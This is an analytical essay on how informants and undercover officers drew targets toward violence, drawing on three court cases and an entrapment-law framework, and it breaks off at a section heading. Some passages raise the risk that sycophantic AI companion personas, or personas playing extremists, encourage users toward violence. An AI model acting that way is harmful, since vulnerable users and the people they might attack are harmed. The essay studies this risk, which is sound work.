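# How far a persuasive handler can push people toward violence, and what this implies for AI personas

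## What it means to push someone toward violence

A handler is someone who keeps up a relationship with another person, the target, to steer what that person does. Some handlers work for the police. For example, an informant befriends a suspect and offers him a part in a bomb plot that officers control from the start. Other handlers want the violence to happen, such as remote recruiters, who coach attackers through messages and never meet them. More recently, people have formed long relationships with chatbots, and a few of those users have gone on to kill. In all these settings, the question is how much the relationship adds to the chance that the target attacks someone.

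Police use the word "handler" more narrowly. In the United Kingdom, the Home Office's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources revised code of practice* (2022) uses it for the officer who directs an undercover source's daily work. In the wider sense the source is the handler, because the source befriends the suspect. The code also gives examples of when a relationship begins. A child whom officials send into a shop once to buy alcohol has probably not formed a relationship with the shopkeeper. But a relationship does exist if the shopkeeper sells only to children he knows and trusts, and an operative comes back several times to befriend him.

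### How a sting operation runs

In a sting operation, the authorities encourage an offence and then punish whoever commits it. *Sting Operations, Undercover Agents, and Entrapment* (Hay, 2005) uses roughly this definition and opens with an example. In August 1995, an informant asked Charles Nunez, whom police in western Massachusetts suspected of selling explosives to gangs, for some pipe bombs. Nunez shopped for the parts with the informant and an undercover state trooper, made nine bombs and sold them for $75. A wire and a hidden camera recorded the dealings, and a court sent him to prison for ten years. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for American police departments, nearly all stings share four elements: an opportunity or enticement, a likely offender, an officer or stand-in who hides their identity, and an arrest at the end.

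Nunez already had the skill and, by reputation, customers. In terrorism stings since 11 September 2001, the target has often contributed much less. Mother Jones' *The Informants*, a magazine investigation of the FBI, describes the usual sequence. An informant reports someone who has, for instance, expressed sympathy for terrorists. Agents check the name against immigration and criminal records. They may then send an undercover operative who poses as a radical and sometimes proposes the plot, provides the explosives and leads the target in a fake oath to al-Qaeda. Once the agents have enough on record, they arrest the target.

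The FBI did not use fake bombs in its terrorism stings at first. For *Explaining the Emergence of Entrapment in Post‑9/11 Terrorism Investigations*, Norris (2019) interviewed 37 people with close knowledge of these cases, and an attorney told him that officials had thought fake bombs too risky, since a suspect might slip away and commit a real attack. By a former agent's account, the FBI began having suspects press the button on a dummy device after mistrials in the case of the Liberty City Seven, a group of Miami men charged with an al-Qaeda plot, because that act looks like the strongest proof of danger and helps persuade juries to convict.

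Rules limit what agents may do, though the limits have changed. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guidelines on FBI Undercover Operations* (1992), since revised, agents needed approval from headquarters to supply goods that the crime required and that the target could not reasonably get elsewhere. An agent who learned of a planned violent crime had to try to discourage it. Later rules made it easier to start looking into someone. *Are Federal Sting Operations in U.S. Counterterrorism Cases Legal?* (Moura, 2021) recounts that since 2008 the FBI has been able to open an "assessment" of a person against whom nobody has made any allegation. The bureau told Moura that all its operations meet legal requirements and answer to all three branches of government. Informants have their own motives, since they can earn large payments or get out of criminal cases against them,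 as The Intercept (2025) noted in its coverage of a recent sting.

In law, inducement is anything the handler does beyond offering the opportunity to commit a crime, such as using money, pressure, friendship or threats. Predisposition is the target's readiness to commit the crime before the handler got involved. Entrapment is a court's finding that the authorities improperly brought about a crime, and countries test for it differently.

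### What an AI companion is

An AI companion is a chatbot built or used for a lasting personal relationship. Its ancestor is ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords to scripted replies. Current chatbots run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and compose a new reply each time. Developers then tune these models by rewarding the replies that people prefer. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, separates products made for companionship, such as Replika and Character.AI, from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In practice the categories overlap, since general-purpose chatbots also hold humanlike conversations and can recall earlier ones, and many people use them as companions. In a Pew Research Center survey cited in the briefing, 1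 in 10 American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 1 in 25 for companionship.

Legislators have not settled on a definition of a chatbot either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) tracks American state and federal bills, some of which define chatbots by their technology, some by how they behave in conversation and some by how companies market them.

An AI persona is the character a chatbot presents. It may be written by a developer, by the user, or by a third party who wants something from the user. The third case is the closest to a human handler. An ordinary companion app differs because its maker wants the user to keep talking, and nobody involved need want violence. But the app still has features a handler would value. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, points to private, sustained, one-to-one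 conversation with a system that tends to agree with its user and simulates human connection. A persona could make violence more likely even if nobody intended it to, so it makes sense to measure its effect without first establishing intent.

### The handler effect

The quantity of interest is a difference between two probabilities for the same person:

Handler effect = P(act with handler) − P(act without handler)

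Two men might each have a 60 per cent chance of committing an attack while a handler is in touch with them. If left alone, one would have had a 55 per cent chance, so the handler added 5 percentage points. The other would have had a 0.1 per cent chance, so the handler added 59.9 points. If both attack, the two cases look the same from outside. A handler can also lower the chance of an attack, for instance when an undercover agent talks a target out of it.

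Nobody ever observes the chance without the handler. The statistician Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference: one can see how a given person turns out with a treatment or without it, never both. A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one. Likewise, once an informant has approached a man, the year in which no informant approached him does not take place. (Strictly, nobody sees the other probability either. What anyone sees is a man who attacked or a man who did not.)

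Holland describes two ways around the problem. Researchers can give the treatment to some people and withhold it from others, then compare the group averages. This gives an average effect but can't establish the effect on any one person, and no researcher could ethically do it with handlers who urge violence. The other way is to assume that, without the treatment, a person would have gone on behaving as he had before. Courts do something like this when they look for signs of predisposition in a defendant's life before the sting. The assumption may be sensible, but Holland stresses that nobody can test it.

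His paper also warns that the effect of a cause is always relative to some alternative. "Without the handler" could mean that everyone leaves the target alone, or that somebody worse finds him. According to Norris, agents and prosecutors often believe that a target who falls for an informant would otherwise have fallen for a real terrorist. He replies that no such active recruiters have been found in the United States. That reply is harder to sustain online, where remote recruiters do exist. The formula above uses the simpler comparison, a target with no handler at all.

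Courts still have to estimate the missing number, and Hay sets out how a rational court would do it. The court starts with the background odds that the target is someone who would have offended anyway, judged on everything except his response to the bait. It then multiplies those odds by the bait's diagnosticity, which is how many times likelier such a person is to take the bait than someone who would not have offended. With background odds of 2 to 1 and a diagnosticity of 5 to 1, the result is 10 to 1. If agents instead pick their target from a population in which one person in a thousand would offend, the same bait raises the odds to only about 1 to 200. If almost anyone would take the bait, because it is a fortune or a threat, the diagnosticity is about 1 to 1 and the odds barely change.

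Some officials reason as if taking the bait always proved that a person was dangerous. "We gave him a test and he failed," an FBI agent told one of the attorneys Norris interviewed. In the Newburgh case, an informant offered a man $250,000. Prosecutors in that case said it was irrelevant whether the defendants had the ability, or maybe even the inclination, to carry out an attack on their own.

### Four outcomes that people confuse

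"Act" in the formula also needs a definition, because four different things are counted as acting: holding a violent view, saying one will act, acting with means the handler supplies, and acting alone.

An invented case illustrates them all. Owen loses his job and comes to believe that anyone who attacked the firm's managers would be in the right. Carl, a friend he met online, writes to him every evening for two months, and one night Owen tells Carl that he will set fire to the office while the managers are inside. Carl brings him a device. Owen leaves it at the door and presses the button, but nothing happens. Carl stops answering. In the spring Owen goes back alone, with materials he found himself, and starts the fire.

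The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko would place Owen's belief and his fire on different pyramids. According to a summary by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, their model treats radical opinion and radical action as separate psychological phenomena. The opinion pyramid rises from neutrality through sympathy and justification to a felt duty to take part, while the action pyramid rises from doing nothing through legal activism and illegal acts to terrorism. McCauley, writing for ProSocial World (2023), adds that many people join militant groups for status, comradeship, revenge or escape from their problems. So the four outcomes need not occur in order, and someone can reach the later ones without ever holding the view.

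A declared intention doesn't fit neatly into either pyramid. Owen made his promise to Carl, who had kept him company every evening, and people say things to keep a friend, to impress him or to get his money. The attempt with Carl's device is stronger evidence, because Owen pressed the button. Fox News lists a similar real case from 2012, in which one of five men near Cleveland tried to set off an undercover agent's fake explosives in a plot to destroy a bridge. Such an attempt doesn't show whether the person would ever have found a weapon, or a plan, without help. We know this about Owen only because of the fire in the spring. A sting can never get that far; if Carl had been an informant, police would have arrested Owen at the office door.

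Legal records make these outcomes even harder to separate. Aziz (2023), who built a database of 646 federal terrorism-related cases against Muslims, describes prosecutors using defendants' old social media posts as proof that they were predisposed to an attack that an informant then devised and led. This treats holding a view as readiness to act. Convictions don't separate the outcomes clearly either. Moura reports that 21 per cent of the charges from international-terrorism stings were for conspiracy, which in most jurisdictions requires an agreement and a minor step, such as driving past the intended target. A conspiracy conviction may reflect little more than a statement of intent.

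### What a handler can change

Carl may have altered three separate things about Owen: whether he wanted to attack, whether he was able to, and when he did it.

Most people think of manipulation as changing someone's motive. In 1992, the U.S. Department of Justice defined entrapment in these terms, as implanting in someone's mind a disposition to offend that was not there before. Ability covers weapons, money, knowledge and accomplices. By supplying these, a handler can enable an attack by a man who is already set on violence but lacks the competence to carry it out, without changing his mind about anything. A chatbot companion that works through text can give information and encouragement but, unlike a human handler, cannot hand anyone a weapon.

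Timing gets less attention, but the handler effect depends on the period over which it is measured. Suppose Owen would certainly have attacked within five years, though not in the first, and Carl brought the attack forward to this winter. The handler effect is then 100 percentage points over one year and zero over five. Both figures are right, and the victims of this winter's attack would have reason to care about the one-year figure. Hay allows for timing when he imagines the clearest case of a wrongly chosen target as a person who, left alone, would have done nothing unlawful "then or at any other time".

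### What the evidence can measure

Each kind of evidence covers only part of how people are pushed toward violence. Court records of stings preserve what the handler offered and how the target answered, often on tape, but only for people who went far enough for prosecutors to charge them. Databases of prosecutions show how common a tactic is among such cases; Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk, for example, coded 317 informant cases for twenty indicators of possible entrapment. Neither source shows how many people handlers approached in total, including those who refused or drifted away. Questionnaires measure what people think and what they say they would do. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) draws on measures of this type, the Activism and Radicalism Intention Scales. Randomised experiments can estimate an average effect, but only on outcomes that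 researchers can ethically provoke, such as a change of opinion. Tests of chatbots capture the chatbot's side of the conversation. ISD examines how systems reply when a user raises extremist themes, in phases that run from priming through reinforcement to behavioural escalation. Chat logs and lawsuits that follow a real attack can show what passed between the attacker and a recruiter or chatbot beforehand, but they do not show how many similar conversations led to no violence.

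## What handlers did in three documented police operations

In three cases, judges had enough tapes, chat logs and testimony to set out a handler's inducements almost week by week. A paid FBI informant in Newburgh, New York, spent most of a year working on a man who eventually planted fake bombs at two synagogues. Canadian police spent four months working on a couple who left home-made devices outside a provincial legislature. In the Australian state of Victoria, an undercover officer chatted online with a 13-year-old boy for ten weeks. The American convictions stood, but courts in Canada and Australia applied different legal tests and stopped the prosecutions. The judges wrote about these stings at such length because the handler's conduct was in dispute, so the cases may not be typical.

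### Newburgh, 2008–2009

Shahed Hussain, the informant, was a Pakistani who had gained asylum in the United States in the 1990s. After a fraud conviction in 2003, he began helping the government to avoid deportation, and from 2007 the FBI paid him. According to the appeal ruling, *United States v. Cromitie* (Newman, 2013), he posed at the Newburgh mosque as a wealthy businessman who knew his religion, and the FBI gave him a house with hidden cameras and microphones. On 13 June 2008, James Cromitie approached him in the mosque car park. Cromitie was 42, had a string of petty drug convictions and worked nights at Walmart for less than $14,000 a year.

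According to Hussain, Cromitie said that day he wanted to die like a martyr and to "do something to America". No tape exists of this meeting or the next four, and Cromitie did not testify. The FBI agent's notes match Hussain's story, but they only record what Hussain told him. In July Hussain said he belonged to Jaish-e-Mohammed, a Pakistani terrorist group, and Cromitie asked to join. Cromitie invented much of what he said about himself, including an Afghan father, trips to Afghanistan and fifteen years in prison for shooting a drug dealer's son. In the findings of fact in *U.S. v. Cromitie*, the trial judge faults the FBI for checking none of these claims before it opened an investigation (McMahon, 2011). Cromitie had no passport and no record of violence.

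Cromitie sounds less sure of himself on the first tape, from 12 October. When Hussain told him that Islam allowed and even required violence against unbelievers, Cromitie answered that nothing would change if the two of them died trying something. A week later Hussain said that Jews caused all the evil in the world and that someone should eliminate them. Cromitie said he didn't want to go that far.

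Over the autumn Cromitie's talk became much more violent. He said he would like to "get a synagogue", bomb a police car with the officer inside, and hit the bridge to New Jersey. Even with the tapes, it is hard to tell how much of this came from him and how much from Hussain. Newman's majority held that Cromitie had volunteered the remark about the synagogue while watching television. Chief Judge Jacobs, who dissented in part, thought Hussain had badgered him into all such specifics. Cromitie named Stewart Airport as a target in December, after Hussain said "Let's pick a target", but Hussain had told him at their first meeting about the military planes that flew from there.

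Hussain met him at least ten times between late October and December, and kept asking him to make a plan, find recruits, get guns and scout locations. McMahon found that he did none of these things. Hussain promised him paradise and, in December, offered his own BMW and some cash, but neither persuaded him to act. "Maybe my mission hasn't come yet," he said when Hussain pointed out how little he had done.

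Then Hussain went abroad for two months. This is the closest the case comes to showing what Cromitie would do without a handler, and he did nothing. "I just dropped everything," he admitted when Hussain came back in late February. While Hussain was away, the FBI agent in charge told airport officials that Cromitie was unlikely to commit an act without the FBI's source. The evidence is limited because two months is short and Cromitie may have been waiting for Hussain, who had said he would be gone for a week.

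When Hussain came back, he talked about money. McMahon found that around this time Hussain offered Cromitie as much as $250,000, roughly eighteen years of Cromitie's Walmart wages. The FBI had authorised $5,000 for each participant. Hussain controlled the recording device and did not tape the offer. At trial he testified that "$250,000" was a code word for the cost of the operation, but neither court believed him. Newman adds that the inducements included a barber shop worth $70,000 and a family holiday in Puerto Rico, and quotes Hussain's testimony that the FBI told him "to go a little bit harder on him". On 23 February Cromitie slapped hands with Hussain at the talk of money, and the next day he photographed planes at Stewart Airport with a camera Hussain had bought him.

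After that, Cromitie disappeared and refused Hussain's calls for six weeks, and the FBI decided that the investigation had gone cold. Its agents thought he might be making money from marijuana, might have taken fright after the trip to the airport, or might have been unable to find lookouts. He and Hussain had often told each other "I love you brother", but affection alone wasn't enough to make him answer Hussain's calls.

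He rang on 5 April 2009. By then he had lost the Walmart job and sold the camera, and he said he had to try to make some money. Hussain replied that he could make him $250,000, "but you don't want it brother". McMahon (2023), in *United States v. Williams*, a later order in the same case, puts this return in early April 2008, which must be a slip, as the two men did not meet until that June and both earlier rulings have April 2009. (The 2011 ruling has a slip of its own. It puts the arrests on 9 May; the other two give 20 May.)

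Cromitie's return became the most damaging fact against him. In 2011 McMahon stressed that he had come back unprompted to a man he believed to be a terrorist, knowing what the man wanted. She also concluded that he did so mainly for the money. These findings can both be true, because Hussain had created the offer and left it open, and Cromitie came back to it when his circumstances got bad enough. A handler who can wait does not need every argument to work immediately.

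At a meeting on 7 April, Hussain pressed Cromitie for an answer. Cromitie said he was thinking, and then, in the same conversation, that he would take down a whole synagogue full of men. Within three days he had introduced Hussain to a friend, David Williams, and the three had gone to the Bronx, where Cromitie photographed synagogues. By 28 April, Onta Williams and Laguerre Payen had joined them.

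Nobody had ever heard these three men talk about attacking anyone. They were poor, Hussain's authorised offer to them was $5,000 each, and McMahon found no sign that anybody had pressured them. David Williams was fully committed within a few days of first hearing of the plan, and on 30 April he bought a pistol. Money and a request from someone they knew won the men over in days, whereas friendship and religious argument had not won Cromitie over in half a year. Part of the difference is that the newcomers only had to agree to be lookouts in a plan that somebody else had already made. Still, Hussain's long cultivation of Cromitie gave him access to three others on whom he had spent almost no time.

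On 6 May Hussain drove three of the four to a warehouse in Connecticut to see fake bombs and fake anti-aircraft missiles. The trip across a state line made the plot a federal crime, and the missiles carried a minimum sentence of 25 years. On 20 May he drove all four to the Bronx. Cromitie could not work out how to arm the device, so Hussain stopped the car and did it for him. While the others kept watch, Cromitie put the bombs into two cars that the FBI had parked outside the synagogues. Agents then arrested all four.

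According to McMahon, the government supplied the targets, weapons, phones, maps and money, and did all of the driving because none of the four had a car or a licence. Newman thought the idea of bombing synagogues, at least, had probably come from Cromitie. Both judges said the FBI would have failed in its duty if it had ignored a man who talked as he did. All four received 25-year prison sentences. In 2023 McMahon ordered the early release of the three recruits and described the group as "hapless, easily manipulated and penurious petty criminals".

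### Nuttall and Korody, 2013

John Nuttall and Amanda Korody, the targets of a Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) operation, were recent converts to Islam who lived in Surrey, outside Vancouver. The RCMP did not offer them a large sum of money. Holzman's commentary on the entrapment ruling in their case, *Terrorism and Entrapment in the Era of Increased Scrutiny of Police*, describes what drew attention to the couple. A neighbour had overheard Nuttall voicing violent beliefs on the phone, someone reported that he was trying to buy a chemical used in explosives, and Canada's intelligence service called him a threat to public safety. A psychiatric nurse who visited him thought he was not mentally ill but might be developmentally delayed.

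*R. v. Nuttall* (Bruce, 2014), the trial judge's decision on whether police had lawfully searched the couple's belongings, records that Nuttall met an undercover policeman, "Officer A", at a petrol station on 23 February 2013. The officer wore traditional Muslim dress, and the plan was only for the two to see each other. A week later he asked Nuttall to help him find his missing niece. Nuttall agreed, and that same day he told the officer that he had plans for jihad but lacked the money and equipment. Police then staged a series of "jobs", errands meant to make Nuttall think he was helping with crimes. The officer had started by asking for a favour that any decent person might have done, and he asked a little more of Nuttall at each later step.

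The errands grew into trips, and in early May Officer A drove the couple to the resort of Whistler. There Nuttall gave a hard drive containing his plan for jihad to a second officer, who took it without speaking. Later that month they toured Victoria, the provincial capital, and Nuttall marked possible targets on paper maps. On the way home he dictated his will to Korody. When he decided that he had to destroy the will, Officer A offered to burn it for him, but the police kept it. Officer A made the same offer for Nuttall's drawings of a bomb and his shopping list, and the police kept those too. Nuttall said that the drawings alone could put him in prison for life, but that he was handing them over because he trusted the officer. By June Officer A was Nuttall's employer and driver, and Nuttall trusted him with his secrets.

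Officer A also increasingly became Nuttall's religious authority. From May onwards, Nuttall asked several times for a "brother" who could tell him whether Islam permitted killing innocent people. According to Global News, he told Officer A that he and his wife would go to hellfire if God did not accept his jihad. Someone outside the operation might have helped him act on this serious doubt. But Blue Line, a Canadian police magazine, reported from the judgment that the officer's superiors had directed him to discourage the couple from seeking spiritual guidance elsewhere. In the 2016 entrapment ruling, which Holzman quotes at length, Bruce found that the police had acted as spiritual advisers and used that role to direct the couple towards violence.

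Nuttall was an exasperating recruit who wanted to fire rockets over the legislature, free prisoners from Guantanamo Bay and target a Vancouver fun run. The police responded with displeasure. Darpan's *Decision Pending On Whether Police Entrapped B.C. Pair Into Committing Terrorism* (2016) describes a covert video in which Officer A berates him over a scheme to hijack a train on a Vancouver Island line that had stopped carrying passengers years before. Nuttall hangs his head and promises to do better next time. At other times the officer threatened to expel him from the organisation. Nuttall was isolated, so expulsion meant losing the officer's friendship as well as the cause.

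The couple believed that Officer A and his associates belonged to al-Qaeda, and the judge found that they expected these men to kill them if they didn't go through with the plan. The Georgia Straight's *Judge overturns convictions of John Nuttall and Amanda Korody* quotes her view that the deceit itself amounted to an implied threat. This kind of pressure is easy to miss in a transcript, because an officer who plays a terrorist convincingly enough doesn't need to threaten a target who already expects terrorists to harm people who let them down.

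In mid-June Officer A took them to the town of Kelowna for three days so that they could plan, and they planned nothing. They did complain to another officer, who was posing as the group's leader, that Officer A was pushing them towards something quick and would not help with the rockets they dreamed of. During the same trip Officer A made an unconditional promise to supply plastic explosive. Bruce's ruling, in a passage that Holzman reproduces, goes through the obstacles he removed:

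- The couple had no explosives or guns, and he said he would take care of both.
- They had no tools, no workshop and nowhere to test a device, and he offered all three.
- He would drive them to the shops, to Victoria and to the place where they would leave the bombs.
- He would do what he could to keep them alive afterwards, so it would not be a suicide mission.

Nuttall himself had raised many of these problems as reasons he could not yet act. Whether or not he meant them as a refusal, they had the same effect, and once they were gone he would have had to say no outright to a man he feared and adored.

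How incapable the couple were is debatable. An RCMP explosives expert who saw Nuttall's drawings in June judged them a couple of steps away from a working device. Bruce, who heard the whole case, found him scatterbrained, inept and unable to stay on a task. These assessments are compatible. Nuttall could copy a diagram from a jihadist magazine, but he did not know how much explosive he needed or where to get it, and without direction he kept returning to rockets.

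In the last week of June the couple wrote a shopping list, Officer A drove them from store to store, and they assembled three pressure-cooker devices in a motel room. A "main brother" arrived to interview them, and another officer filmed them explaining their beliefs. The police then took the devices away and filled them so that they could not explode. In the early hours of 1 July, Canada Day, Officer A drove the couple to the legislature, where they put the devices in the bushes. They had done more of the work themselves than Cromitie had. On one recording, Nuttall said that he wanted to kill and maim countless people. Later that day, Officer A told the couple to leave for a flight out of the country, though no flight existed, and officers arrested them outside a hotel room as they left.

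A jury found both guilty in June 2015, Bruce halted the case for entrapment in July 2016, and the appeal court upheld her decision in December 2018, according to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Judicial Stay in Terrorism Case Upheld by Court of Appeal* (2018). CKPG Today's *B.C. Appeal Court upholds stay in terror case over alleged bomb plot* reports that the three appeal judges were unanimous, though they found some errors in her analysis. Korody's lawyer said in Pender Litigation's *Undercover Operation Was "A Travesty of Justice"* that the police had turned the lives of two marginalised people into a "fantasy world". That description is partisan, but it fits the trips, the jobs and the mysterious brothers better than "persuasion" does, because very little of what Officer A did was argument.

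### Carrick, 2021

The officer who befriended Thomas Carrick communicated with him through messages and never drove him anywhere or gave him anything. That makes this case the closest of the three to what a chatbot could do.

*CDPP v Carrick (a pseudonym)* (Fleming, 2023), a magistrate's decision in the Children's Court of Victoria, describes Carrick as an autistic boy of 13 with an IQ of 71, no friends and a tendency to fixate. His fixations included the Islamic State group (ISIS) and aviation. In late 2020 child protection staff told the Australian Federal Police that he had threatened a girl at school and sent another pupil a picture of a decapitated body. In April 2021 his parents went to a police station and asked for help, because Carrick was watching ISIS videos and had asked his mother to buy ingredients for a bomb. His father said he was prepared to sacrifice his son for the safety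 of the community.

Victoria Police first tried to help the boy. Its unit for countering violent extremism gave him a case manager, an imam met him regularly and set him homework, and he kept seeing his psychologist. A police psychologist concluded in May that he had no ideology and knew little about Islam. ISIS gave him something to be absorbed in and a topic that got him attention.

There were signs that the attempts to turn the boy away from extremism were working. An officer who went through his phone found that the interests in his 2020 searches had not carried over into 2021. On 22 July his psychologist reported that the extent and depth of his violent ideas seemed to have waned since the police became involved, perhaps because he felt that people were taking his concerns seriously, and that the imam had helped too. This evidence is thin, since it comes from one clinician's impression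 and one device, and his parents had seen him watching the videos on a computer only three months earlier. But all of it dates from before the undercover officer's first message. The same day the psychologist wrote, a committee of senior police met to consider a criminal investigation of the boy. An assistant commissioner who attended had been told that the attempts had brought no improvement.

The committee approved an investigation to run alongside the help. The investigation went to a joint counter-terrorism team of federal police, state police and the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic intelligence agency. On 29 July the team's undercover officer wrote to the boy, posing as a 24-year-old Muslim from New South Wales. This persona was the first ISIS sympathiser in Australia the boy had ever met. In that first chat the boy asked whether the officer was a spy,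 and mentioned that he himself was 13. The officer, in character, called the authorities dogs and warned the boy that they were everywhere.

The boy and the officer were in touch on 55 of the next 71 days, often more than once a day, during school breaks, in the evening and late at night. Their chats fill 1,400 pages, about 25 for each day of contact. The great majority are about food, girls, school, football, planes and what the boy hoped to do with his life. The officer told colleagues that he would have to talk about food and the airline Emirates because the boy always came back to them. The boy sent him a photo of himself, a voice message and once a copy of his homework, and worried about the officer's mother.

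In the same message to his colleagues, he raised a problem he never really solved. He asked whether he should ignore the jihad talk or say something against it. He wrote that he had to be careful not to encourage the boy, but that he also needed to fit his persona. A convincing ISIS sympathiser can't keep disapproving of ISIS, so playing the character pushed him towards approval, whatever he intended. An AI persona set up to play an extremist faces similar pressure, and the good intentions of whoever wrote it might not help.

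The first persona then introduced the boy to a second, played by the same officer, who was supposedly overseas and held more extreme views. These chats were less frequent but went further. The second persona told the boy that his plan to build a bomb or kill a federal police officer was a good one, and that he would make a good sniper or suicide bomber. But when the boy asked whether it was all right to kill primary school children, the second persona rebuked him at once. The officer also testified that he thought the boy, who had at one point asked whether he could join "the kids section of ISIS", had little capacity to carry out either kind of attack and was living partly in a fantasy.

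The boy did not know that the two were the same man, so it looked to him as if two people thought well of him. He was lonely, and he had found that violent talk impressed the only people who wrote back. A police psychologist who read some of the chats noticed that he was inventing exploits, including a bomb he claimed to have made, perhaps to seem a worthy collaborator. If she was right, the friendship led him to make up some of the evidence.

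Ten days after the first message, the boy sent a photograph of himself in his school uniform and a face mask, holding a knife on which he had written "ISIS". A few days later, during what his parents thought was a visit from the support team, police searched his bedroom and found a knife. Nobody told the parents, the psychologist or the imam about the officer. The case manager asked to share information with the psychologist, but the joint team refused. The case manager also asked, without success, for someone to take away the boy's devices. He turned 14 in September, and on 6 October police charged him with being a member of a terrorist organisation and advocating terrorism. They did not charge him with preparing an attack, the offence they had set out to investigate.

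In court, the police said that the support programme had priority over the investigation, and that a psychologist had advised the officer on how to communicate with an autistic 13-year-old. The assistant commissioner testified that he would never have approved an investigation that incited the boy to terrorism, and that nobody had told him the chats were harming the programme. The detective superintendent on the case said that the programme was not working, that the boy's behaviour online was escalating, and that prosecution is the preferred outcome in terrorism cases. Their defence has some basis. The boy had made threats long before the officer appeared, and if the police had left him alone, he might have befriended someone more dangerous. During the operation he got in touch with someone apparently in Syria, who talked vaguely about attacks and asked him for $2,000.

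Fleming accepted very little of it. She found that the officer had groomed the boy, fed his fixation and given him new vocabulary, including racist language, which the boy copied. She thought the support programme was doomed from the first message. She did not consider the superintendent a reliable witness. One example of escalation in the superintendent's reports was the boy's reaction to a terrorist attack in New Zealand, and Fleming noted that it came from a conversation the officer had started. She also found that police had waited for the boy's fourteenth birthday because a younger child would have been harder to prosecute. In October 2023 she stopped the case permanently.

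She attributed the change in the boy directly to the two personas. The timing supports her, as does the copied language, which is especially strong evidence of influence. But this is a before-and-after comparison of one child, whose behaviour also got worse whenever his school suspended him and who had at least one other extremist contact. The chats do show that text alone was enough to build a strong attachment within weeks, even though the boy had suspected from the start that he was writing to a spy.

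### What each handler supplied

All three handlers offered friendship and some encouragement to violence, but their methods otherwise had little in common. Money seems to have been the deciding factor in Newburgh, while fear and dependence mattered more in British Columbia. In both of those operations the handler also provided explosives and a ride, and someone planted a device. Carrick's handler provided neither, and police arrested the boy before it became clear whether words alone would have moved him closer to violence.

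| | Newburgh (Hussain) | Nuttall and Korody (Officer A and colleagues) | Carrick (one officer, two personas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Friendship** | Eleven months from first meeting to arrest, with professions of love on both sides | Four months of errands and trips with an isolated couple | Chats on 55 of 71 days, mostly about ordinary life |
| **Ideology** | Religious arguments for violence, hatred of Jews, promises of paradise | Acted as spiritual adviser and discouraged outside guidance | Fed an existing fixation, praised violent ideas, brought up a real attack |
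| **Money** | Up to $250,000, a BMW, a barber shop and a holiday for Cromitie; $5,000 each for the others | Promised to finance a workable plan | None in the judgment |
| **Threats** | None, according to the courts | Anger, threats of expulsion, and an implied threat of death | None in the judgment, though he warned of spies everywhere |
| **Plan** | Devised by the FBI; the synagogue idea probably came from Cromitie | Nuttall drew the device; police pressed the couple to drop other ideas and settle on it | None; the officer approved of the boy's own ideas |
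| **Materials** | Fake bombs and missiles, camera, phones, maps | Explosive filling, tools, a room to work in | None |
| **Transport** | All of it | To the shops, the motel and the target | None |
| **How far the target went** | Cromitie placed three fake bombs while three recruits kept watch | Built three devices and placed them at the legislature | Violent talk and a photograph with a knife; no attempted attack |

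## Whether the person would have acted anyway

No judge can find out what Cromitie, Nuttall or Korody would have done if the police had left them alone, but courts still have to rule on entrapment claims. American federal courts mainly ask whether the target was already predisposed to the crime, while Canadian and British courts look mainly at how the police behaved. Chiao's *Policing Entrapment*, a chapter on Canadian terrorism cases, argues that both approaches are indirect ways of asking whether the accused would have committed this offence, or a sufficiently similar one, without the police. On that view, an entrapment ruling is a rough estimate of the handler effect by someone who has heard the evidence. The rulings are less useful as estimates than they look, mostly because courts often ask whether the target would have said yes to some other recruiter, not whether he would have acted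 if left alone.

### The American test: what was already in the target's mind

Before 1932, a federal defendant in New York could escape conviction just by showing that officials had induced the crime. Judge Newman traced how this changed in *United States of America v. Cromitie (Williams)* (2013), the Second Circuit's appeal ruling in the Newburgh case. In *Sorrells v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court shifted attention to the defendant's state of mind. The government could not prosecute a man if its own officers had conceived the crime and lured him into it, but inducement alone was no longer a defence. According to Allen (1999), the justices struggled to find any authority for such a defence, and decided that Congress had not meant the law in question to apply to people officials had entrapped. Justice Roberts would have relied on the courts' own supervisory powers, which would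 have shifted the focus to what the officers did. His view lost, and federal law has concentrated on the defendant ever since.

A year later Judge Learned Hand listed three ways to prove predisposition. Prosecutors could show that the defendant had committed similar crimes, had an "already formed design" to commit this one, or had agreed readily when someone suggested it. In George Sherman's case, Hand said the underlying question was whether the accused was "ready and willing" to commit the offence whenever an opportunity came. The Supreme Court threw out Sherman's conviction in 1958. Lawyers still cite that decision for the two parts of the defence, that the government induced the crime and that the defendant was not predisposed to commit it.

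Church explains in *United States v. Cabrera*, a note on a 2021 ruling, that a defendant claiming entrapment need only offer "some credible" evidence that the government initiated the crime. The prosecution must then prove predisposition beyond a reasonable doubt. Juries usually decide the matter, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *646. Recent Entrapment Cases*, but a judge can find entrapment "as a matter of law" when no reasonable jury could find predisposition.

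The U.S. Supreme Court (1992) did this in *Jacobson v. United States*. Government agents had sent Jacobson mail and other communications for 26 months before he ordered child pornography by post. The justices held, by five votes to four, that the prosecution had not shown a predisposition independent of the agents' contact with him. They also required the predisposition to predate the agents' first approach. Newman found their support for that rule "curious", because earlier courts had mostly required only that it predate the inducement.

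The difference matters a great deal when the handler is a friend. The Second Circuit said in 1983 that cultivating a target's friendship before proposing a crime is not inducement. Any willingness that grew during months of friendship would therefore have counted as the target's own under the older rule, whereas under *Jacobson* only what he was ready to do before he met the handler should count.

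Newman admitted in a footnote that ready agreement is awkward evidence of predisposition. A jury can't tell from a quick yes whether a man has waited years for the chance or has never thought about it before. Newman suggested that the law perhaps relies on jurors to convict people who would probably have agreed if someone other than a government agent had asked.

That comparison differs from the one in the handler effect. Suppose a man would help any recruiter who asked, but no recruiter will ever come to his town. An American jury could properly find him predisposed. But he would do nothing if left alone, so if he attacks at an informant's urging, nearly all of the probability of the attack came from the informant.

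### The Canadian and British tests: what the police did

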